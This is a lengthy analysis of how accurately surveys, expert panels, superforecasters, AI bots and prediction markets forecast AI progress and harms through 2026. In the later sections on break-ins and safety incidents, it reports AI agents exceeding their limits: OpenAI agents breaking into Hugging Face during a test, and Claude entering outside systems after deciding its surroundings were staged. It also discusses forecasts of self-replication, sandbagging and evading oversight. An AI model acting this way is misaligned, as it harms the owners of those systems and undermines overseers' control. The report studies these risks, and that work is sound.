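Staff of the AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario has its own Cybench forecast, did particularly well on this question. But two of the three named staff members did worst on RE-Bench and the third did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they predicted too much progress. Their success on this question could reflect special insight into hacking or a general expectation of fast progress.

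### OpenAI's risk levels

The next four questions were about danger, and here the organisers used OpenAI's own ratings as the outcome. The company's Preparedness Framework of 2023 set out how it would track catastrophic risks from its models. It had four categories:

- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe or do;
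- model autonomy, which includes the abilities to resist being shut down and to improve itself.

OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category. The questions used the "pre-mitigation" rating, which describes a model before the company adds safeguards. If that rating was high or critical, OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards before release.

For each category, participants gave the probability that OpenAI would report a model one level higher by the end of 2025.

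| Question | Median probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises from low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.1600 |
| CBRN rises from medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.4900 |
| Model autonomy rises from low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion rises from medium to high | 40% | no result | none |

The three squared gaps add up to 0.7725. Dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

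Three questions are too few to prove much, though. Even if the median probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes were independent, the score would be worse than 0.25 about 40% of the time. The outcomes weren't independent, because one company was rating its own models and better coding skills tend to raise both the cybersecurity and the autonomy ratings.

Epoch AI credits the median forecaster with correctly expecting the rises in cybersecurity and autonomy. This is fair, but forecasts of 60% and 65% are close to 50%, so they deserve only modest credit. Both questions also resolved very early. Before OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, its Deep Research agent, which searches the web and writes reports, had reached medium on cybersecurity, and a small model called o3-mini had reached medium on autonomy.

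The 30% forecast for CBRN weapons accounted for most of the error in the score. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, enough help to create a known kind. Many forecasters argued that new kinds of threat would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated how much a model could help a novice. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met that part of the definition.

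It is less clear whether the question should have counted at all. OpenAI's new framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities and no longer uses the CBRN category. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that this change made the question impossible to resolve and that they would mark it ambiguous, but they later scored it as a yes. If they had marked it ambiguous, the Brier score on the two remaining questions would have been 0.141, which looks fairly good. So whether the forecasters did better than a coin toss depends on how the organisers chose to score this question.

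The persuasion question shows another weakness in relying on a company's classification. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools. After that, nobody could say whether a model had reached the high level. If OpenAI had kept the category, the four-question score would have been 0.233 if the answer was no and 0.283 if it was yes.

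OpenAI wrote the definitions, ran the tests and decided when to publish. It had an incentive to keep its ratings low because a high rating brought extra obligations. Epoch AI thinks participants gave this incentive slightly too much weight. A cautious company might also declare a high rating before it is sure. There is still a decent case for using the ratings, because they are public and outsiders can rarely test a model without its safeguards. But the questions measured only what OpenAI would say about its models' capabilities. None covered whether an agent would attack anyone or how much damage would follow, so the survey provides no track record for misbehaviour claims or harm claims.

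### Revenue and public concern

The last two questions were about how customers and the public would respond to AI, and the forecasters missed both, in opposite directions.

The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. As with Cybench, participants had an outdated starting point. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was about 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, which is still far too low, since actual revenue reached about 4.8 times that starting point.

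Cotra, who finished third overall, made the same mistake with a forecast of $17 billion. Cotra first thought the cause was misreading the question as asking for the year's total revenue, but then worked out that the forecast had come from multiplying the survey's starting figure by a guessed growth rate. Epoch AI found little sign that many participants had misread the question. Only two of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts were clearly thinking of full-year totals. Most of the group seem not to have expected such fast growth. They were also overconfident, as only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share for any question.

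To measure public concern, the organisers used a monthly Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that 2% would name computers or advancing technology. The result was 0.625%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. The question resolved to the average of the four most recent monthly polls, according to Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. A few participants forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public. But the poll records only what people name as the country's top problem, so it doesn't count those who worry a good deal about AI but consider another problem, such as inflation, more important.

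Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on these questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That seems right, and the outdated revenue figure is an example, but a lack of data doesn't explain the direction of the errors. People who think constantly about AI may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. The revenue miss is harder to explain this way, because some of the people most bullish about AI still expected businesses to spend much less on it than they actually spent.

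### Short and long timelines

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Most scores on the forecasting leaderboard fall between −6 and 2, and higher is better. On the benchmark questions, the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group averaged 0.059. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

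A one-year survey can't settle when machines will replace human workers, and good results on it are weak evidence for anyone's view of the 2030s. The AI Futures Project points out that the median participant expected human-level machines in 2030 and that the benchmark forecasts were about right, so a naive reading would put AI roughly on track for 2030. But the participants who expected a later date did equally well on the same questions. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will replace human workers, if one of them thinks the scores have little bearing on real jobs. Epoch AI names Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, as a pair who disagree in this way.

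### The 2026 survey

The organisers' second survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI tools speed up people's work. The forecasts run to 31 December 2026, so final results are not yet available, but some of the underlying numbers are already known.

Revenue has again grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year by August, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026. This is close to the $110 billion that Cotra forecast for the end of December, which also included xAI. The total is slightly imprecise because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Progress in mathematics has been even greater. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone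 underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have been betting on copies of several of the questions. One concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. The record was 154 in January. By April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave about a 73% chance that it would reach at least 170 by the end of the year. Traders on *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave about an 86% chance that the year's last YouGov poll would find more Americans seeing mainly drawbacks in AI than mainly benefits.

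The question on METR's time horizon may be the hardest to resolve. It concerns the doubling time across the record-setting models of the preceding twelve months. The rules allow a successor to METR's original task set only if its tasks are comparably difficult at each length, and Lifland will have to decide whether the longer tasks in METR's November update qualify. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave about a 70% chance that the doubling time would be under four and a half months. One trader calculated that it would be 3.7 months if METR published nothing more.

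## Domain experts, superforecasters and AI systems as forecasters

The 421 people in the AI Digest survey volunteered, whereas a government that wants a forecast usually chooses whom to ask. It can ask domain experts, who know the subject but may never have tracked the accuracy of their predictions, or superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records but may know little about AI. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s.

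Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has asked domain experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI. Nearly all the direct comparisons between the two groups come from this institute, so any flaw in how it recruits people or words its questions would affect most of the evidence.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

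Between June and October 2022, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

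The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

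Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
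| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts look clearly better on these four questions, but the four results largely reflect the same surprise about the pace of language model progress. Experts seem to have expected fast progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

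These questions are mostly about AI progress in general, and none of the four outcomes in the table required an agent to use tools. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out, when few people outside the field had used a language model.

Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. For someone commissioning a forecast, asking many people and checking their answer against a trend line therefore matters more than which kind of people they ask.

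### Biological risk

In a study of whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic, forecasters also underestimated how quickly the models would improve. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated when models would reach certain capabilities and how much each capability would add to the risk. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

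That mistake matters because the risk estimates depended on whether models could match the virologists. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, but a 1.5% chance if models matched the virologists. An official who relied on the 0.3% figure because the capability was supposedly years away would have been using the wrong number before the study was published.

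The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders.

In a later experiment, forecasters made the opposite error. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Beforehand, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and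 Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The results amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from the models, but the 27% forecast looks much too high. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

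A model can pass a virology exam years earlier than forecast and still give a beginner little help in the laboratory. However, the trial used models from summer 2025, and the forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach 11% by 2030. In both studies, the models advised people rather than acting as agents.

### Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer five or six questions about AI roughly every month. Unlike one-off surveys, repeated surveys can show whether forecasters learn from their mistakes. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters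 and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year for full participation and can win prizes for accuracy, so they have some reason to say what they believe.

More than half of the computer scientists on the panel are professors, and twelve panellists have appeared on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. But those who accepted the invitation differ from the full group invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at the leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed, but weighting can't show how the laboratory staff who declined would have answered.

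The panel's forecasts give little support to the common assumption that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on 68 forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small enough that real but modest differences could have gone undetected. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result applies more to the wider industry than to the companies building the most capable agents.

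Disagreement within each profession is much larger. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. A policymaker who consults a computer scientist and an economist will probably hear different views, but their professions are unlikely to be the reason.

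Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers. On the same 68 forecasts, Murphy and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart in 69% of cases, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26%. Some gaps were wide. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. METR (2025) found similar agreement in a pilot study on whether AI would speed up AI research. The median expert gave a 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster gave 18%, assuming AI beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects.

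These comparisons cover the groups' expectations, not their accuracy. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare accuracy as questions resolve, but most won't resolve for years.

### How the panel's forecasts are doing

Events have already settled a few of the panel's questions, some well before their deadlines. Those questions appear below, along with two that are still open.

| Question | Median expert | What has happened |
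|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Best score on the same benchmark by the end of 2030 | 33% | at least 33% |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20% chance | yes, in September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May; open |
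| US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system by 2030 | 50% chance | one near miss; open |

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The panel made its forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert expected at the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The forecast was still much too low, but an error of about three problems sounds less dramatic than an error of five years.

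The Millennium Prize forecast was a bigger miss. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. In their written reasons, panellists who gave high probabilities most often cited a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Most of the low forecasters did not mention the claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. OpenAI rather than DeepMind solved that problem, only a few months later than he had predicted.

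These misses probably exaggerate how much the panel underestimates progress. If a benchmark record passes a 2030 forecast in 2026, the forecast was too low, but nobody can confirm that a 2030 forecast was too high until 2030. Forecasts that are too high, perhaps including the one about driverless cars, will therefore take years to identify. This problem applies less to the LiveCodeBench forecast for 2026, which covered only about a year and was also too low.

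The time-horizon forecasts bear most directly on agents. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Most of the growth that forecasters expected by the end of the year had therefore appeared within three weeks of the survey opening.

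The panel also forecast when an AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. To reach 8 hours by the end of 2030, the horizon would have to double about every 23 months, or about every 13 months to reach it by the end of 2028. The Mythos Preview result alone was slightly more than one doubling.

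Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of 2022. They had also changed their minds more since the panel began. Both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' caution about AI in 2022 may have been a habit that worked well on other subjects, and they seem to be correcting it.

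### What the panel expects to go wrong

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the panel made forecasts about serious harm from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters give a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, though this is only a rough guide.

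They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, either of which could happen with or without an agent. None of the questions that the institute highlights from this survey is about whether an agent would break out of a test or enter a company's systems unprompted, so the panel has no track record on the kind of incident that became public a few weeks later.

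The cybercrime forecast will probably be the first of these harm forecasts to resolve. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The total covers all online crime, with or without AI, so we would learn little about what agents had done even if the forecast proved accurate.

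The outcome of the question about government restrictions depended on the word "release". On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count because the question concerned a system's initial release, and both models were already out. Forecasters who had expected governments to start blocking access to powerful models were substantially right but received no credit.

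For catastrophes, the estimated probabilities are lower and much harder to check. The median expert gives a 1% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 0.08% if it is slow. Using the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, so a government cannot use short-term accuracy to decide whose view of these risks to adopt.

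### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are the newest forecasters. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared them with people since 2024. In each season, a team of its professional forecasters and a team of bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
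|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer gap is tiny. Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the two teams were equal, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The result also depends heavily on the choice of bots. The bot team had the ten best, and a team of all 274 would have scored −12.08.

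AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, in September 2026. AFP reported the following month, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that no AI had won before. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now considers them close to top human performance (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but he was reversing his published view, and the Metaculus scores support his new one.

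The comparison with superforecasters is weaker. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving AI systems with old forecasts from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their predictions. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because its business depends on superforecasters, but the objection is sound. The institute itself had listed the age of its human data as a caveat, and it planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in the autumn.

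Neither contest provides much evidence about how well forecasters predict AI risk. In the spring, Metaculus scored 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench draws many of its questions from data on armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, and takes the rest from prediction platforms. Both contests' headline results combine all subjects, with no separate score for questions about whether agents will misbehave or cause harm. The Metaculus questions also resolved within months, while many of the warnings that governments have to weigh cover periods of years.

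## Forecasting platforms on break-ins, self-copying and disasters

Since 2023, users of public forecasting platforms have also answered questions about what agents might do wrong. Metaculus combines the probabilities that its users enter. Manifold's odds are a market price that rises when traders buy "yes" shares and falls when they buy "no". The RAND Forecasting Initiative pooled forecasts much as Metaculus does until it closed, leaving an archive of 298 scored questions. Few of the questions about agents attracted many forecasters. One had 132, several had fewer than twenty, and one had two.

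### Early questions about harm

In the spring of 2023 many programmers were trying Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could work towards a goal over many steps. That May, Metaculus opened *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have...* (2023), a question about when somebody would first do serious harm with such an agent. Over four weeks, 43 people gave a median forecast of 5 May 2024, with quartiles at 30 November 2023 and 13 January 2025. All three dates had passed by November 2025, when the question was still unresolved. Metaculus had scheduled its resolution for 1 January 2027.

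Misuse probably counts, because the full title includes the words "used to do", so the obvious candidate is the Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The disclosure came eighteen months after the forecasters' median date and ten months after their upper quartile. They had put about 21% on the period between January 2025 and the end of 2026, so this result would be only mildly surprising. If a grader decides that breaking into a handful of organisations is not "significant" harm, the forecast was too early by even more.

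Forecasters gave larger disasters far lower odds. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely...*, Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and it resolved "no". Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some...* (2023) had the same deadline and a final forecast of 0.4% from 132 forecasters, and it also resolved "no". Manifold's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed...* covered theft by AI cyberattack over the same period. Six people traded on it, and it also resolved "no".

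These low forecasts are less impressive than they seem. The two Metaculus questions stayed open until 31 December 2024, and the 0.4% and 1% come from the end of that period, when hardly any time remained for a disaster to happen. Metaculus had also listed the infrastructure question at 1% in October 2024, with more than two months to go. Around September 2024, however, Manifold's copy of the cyberattack question stood at 30%. The months between the two figures explain part of the gap between 30% and 0.4%, but probably not most of it.

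The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption...* (2025) covered attacks on the critical infrastructure of G20 countries before July 2026. It opened on 19 December 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts. The final forecast was a 4% probability, and the question resolved "no".

The criteria are unusually careful, and a single attack had to meet all of them. A credible body also had to attribute the attack to a state, and all of this had to happen in public within about six months. Spying that disrupted nothing did not count, which would have ruled out the 2025 spying campaign even if it had happened later. Taken separately, each criterion looks easy to meet. AI-written phishing messages counted as sufficient use of AI, and a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million counted as sufficient disruption. The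 background to the question also cited a survey in which half of critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. The forecasters seem to have understood how much the combined conditions narrowed the question. Again, the 4% is the last forecast before closing, and the question was not about agents acting against anyone's wishes.

### Break-ins

Twenty-nine forecasters, possibly including some bots, gave a 5% chance of a break-in before 2025 in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access...* (2024). The question resolved "no", but 5% seems high for the period it covered. The question opened on 9 December 2024 and closed to forecasts the next day, which left about three weeks until the end of the year. A steady 5% chance every three weeks would add up to nearly 60% over a year. Few of the forecasters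 can have meant that, and more likely they saw little reason to distinguish between 5% and 1% on a question that would be over by New Year.

In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 95% chance that an AI would independently break into another computer system before 2033. On a similar question, about when an AI would gain unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment, their median forecast was 6 June 2029.

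These two forecasts aren't very consistent. If the chance of a break-in were the same every month, a 95% chance of one before 2033 would put the median in the summer of 2027, two years earlier than users of the second question put it. On the same assumption, the first forecast implies about a 25% chance of a break-in by 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the second implies about 12%. Both figures would be lower if forecasters expected the risk to grow as agents improved, which they probably did.

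Judging by the second question's title, the event came almost three years before the median forecast. It actually happened even earlier, because Claude had broken into outside systems in January 2026, though nobody outside Anthropic could have known until July. Still, events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight, so this miss alone doesn't show that the forecasters reasoned badly.

Manifold traders had similar long-term expectations. In April 2025, 40 traders in the market *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access...* gave an 88% chance of a break-in before 2033. One trader pointed out that the market was due to close in 2030, three years before the deadline in its title. In February 2026, five traders in *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems...* were more doubtful, giving a 60% chance by the end of 2045 despite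 the longer period.

That last question covers only a "deployed" AI system, and that word may determine how it resolves. The Hugging Face agents were in a test and the Medicare agent was apparently in training, so a strict grader could leave the market open after a year with several confirmed break-ins. The word "independently" is nearly as hard to apply. Experts who agreed on what the Hugging Face agents had done disagreed about whether to call them rogue, and they would presumably disagree about "independently" too.

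### A bet on the "first real AI safety incident"

Two Manifold markets from 2025 show how little a question's wording can matter to traders. The first was based on a prediction by Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, that the first real AI safety incident would occur in 2025. Toews suggested that an AI might secretly copy itself to another server or hide its abilities during a test, and thought that probably no one would be harmed. In April 2025, Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* stood at 48%, with 14 traders. By October it was at 40%, with 18 traders.

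Toews's own verdict would settle the market. One trader disliked this and offered to bet the odds down to 20% if somebody wrote stricter criteria, then wrote them. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required a misaligned agent to cause either a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, or a real security breach. It also required unambiguous proof that the AI had acted "maliciously and intentionally" in pursuit of goals that neither its users nor its developers intended. In May 2025, traders gave a 47% chance to an incident involving death, injury or damage and 46% to a security breach.

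The stricter market should have had a much lower probability than the looser one, but the two were almost equal. Traders seem to have bet on whether there would be an AI safety incident in general and paid little attention to the exact resolution criteria. Another user complained that nothing would ever meet the standard of proof, and that this would reveal more about the resolver than about the question.

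The complaint was fair. No publicly documented case from 2025 clearly met the standard, and many of the 2026 break-ins would barely meet it, if at all. IST quotes Claude reasoning that its planned action would be a real attack, and "not okay", if it were on the real internet. Claude then decided its surroundings were staged and went ahead. That was reckless, but hard to call unambiguous malice.

Toews (2025) marked the original prediction wrong in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. He considered the Chinese spying campaign but didn't count it because people had set the goals and directed the main steps. In his view, no AI had yet gone rogue, though he said one eventually would. He deserves credit for this verdict, since he was grading his own forecast and could easily have been more generous.

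### Self-copying

Forecasts of self-copying have run well ahead of the public record. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required an AI to break into a second computer and install AI software there that then did the same to a third. The AI had to control the process rather than spread like an ordinary virus. The odds were still 12% in December 2024, the last month before the deadline. With 105 traders, the market wasn't tiny by Manifold's standards. Two years later there was still no documented case.

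A market with a longer horizon gave a higher probability. In January 2025, 17 traders on Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* put the chance of an AI spreading across the internet like a virus before 2030 at 82%. To count, the AI must reach at least 50 devices, ten of them belonging to somebody else, at least one of its copies must copy itself, and it must keep spreading without a human in control. A deliberate release counts as much as an accident, so the 82% is not the chance of an AI escaping. For example, if a criminal launches an AI worm in 2028 and it spreads by itself, the answer will be "yes" even if the AI did what its maker wanted.

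Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* also covers both a virus that somebody deliberately builds around a neural network and an AI that spreads to gain computing power or avoid being switched off. The evidence has to be "compelling (to me)", meaning the author, so traders are partly betting on one person's judgement.

Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) concerns only the ability to self-replicate. In February 2025 its median forecast was 5 November 2026, which has now passed. Only two people contributed to that median, so it would not show how well crowds forecast, whether it was right or wrong.

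### Large losses

Three Manifold markets concern how much damage AI would do in 2026. The most relevant is *Will there be an AI loss of control incident that causes over...*, with a threshold of $100 million. In May, 26 traders put the probability at 25%. To count, an AI must directly cause a measurable loss by acting in ways its developers did not intend, evading oversight or behaving autonomously in harmful ways. Misuse by humans doesn't count. At the start of December, no documented incident met these terms.

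Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* resolves yes if a company worth over $10 billion loses more than $1 billion, goes bankrupt or loses half its market value because of its own AI agent. In April, six traders put the chance at 21%. No such case was on record by December.

Manifold's market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* has several deadlines. In October 2025, its 71 traders put the chance of such an incident at 8% by the end of that year, 25% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.

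The market's creator clarified in the comments what would count. A disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the person does the planning and uses the AI as a research assistant. An incident that happens because humans failed to check on an AI as their contract required is "a clear YES". By contrast, two Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions exclude incidents caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI, according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post comparing the two platforms.

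After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper of the Harvard Kennedy School told Scientific American that he took this to mean OpenAI had not had such monitoring before. If a similar attack cost $1 billion, Manifold could resolve "yes" while a strict grader at Metaculus could exclude the same event as negligence.

The Metaculus odds were high despite the exclusion, which would be expected to lower them. In October 2025, dschwarz and will_aldred's question appeared beside an 80% forecast for a malfunction that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion before 2032. The figure for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion was 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied roughly 16% by 2031 for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The 40% Metaculus forecast was more than twice as high, even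 though it was for a worse disaster on both measures. Differences in wording can hardly explain that gap, so the two groups must have had very different views of the risk.

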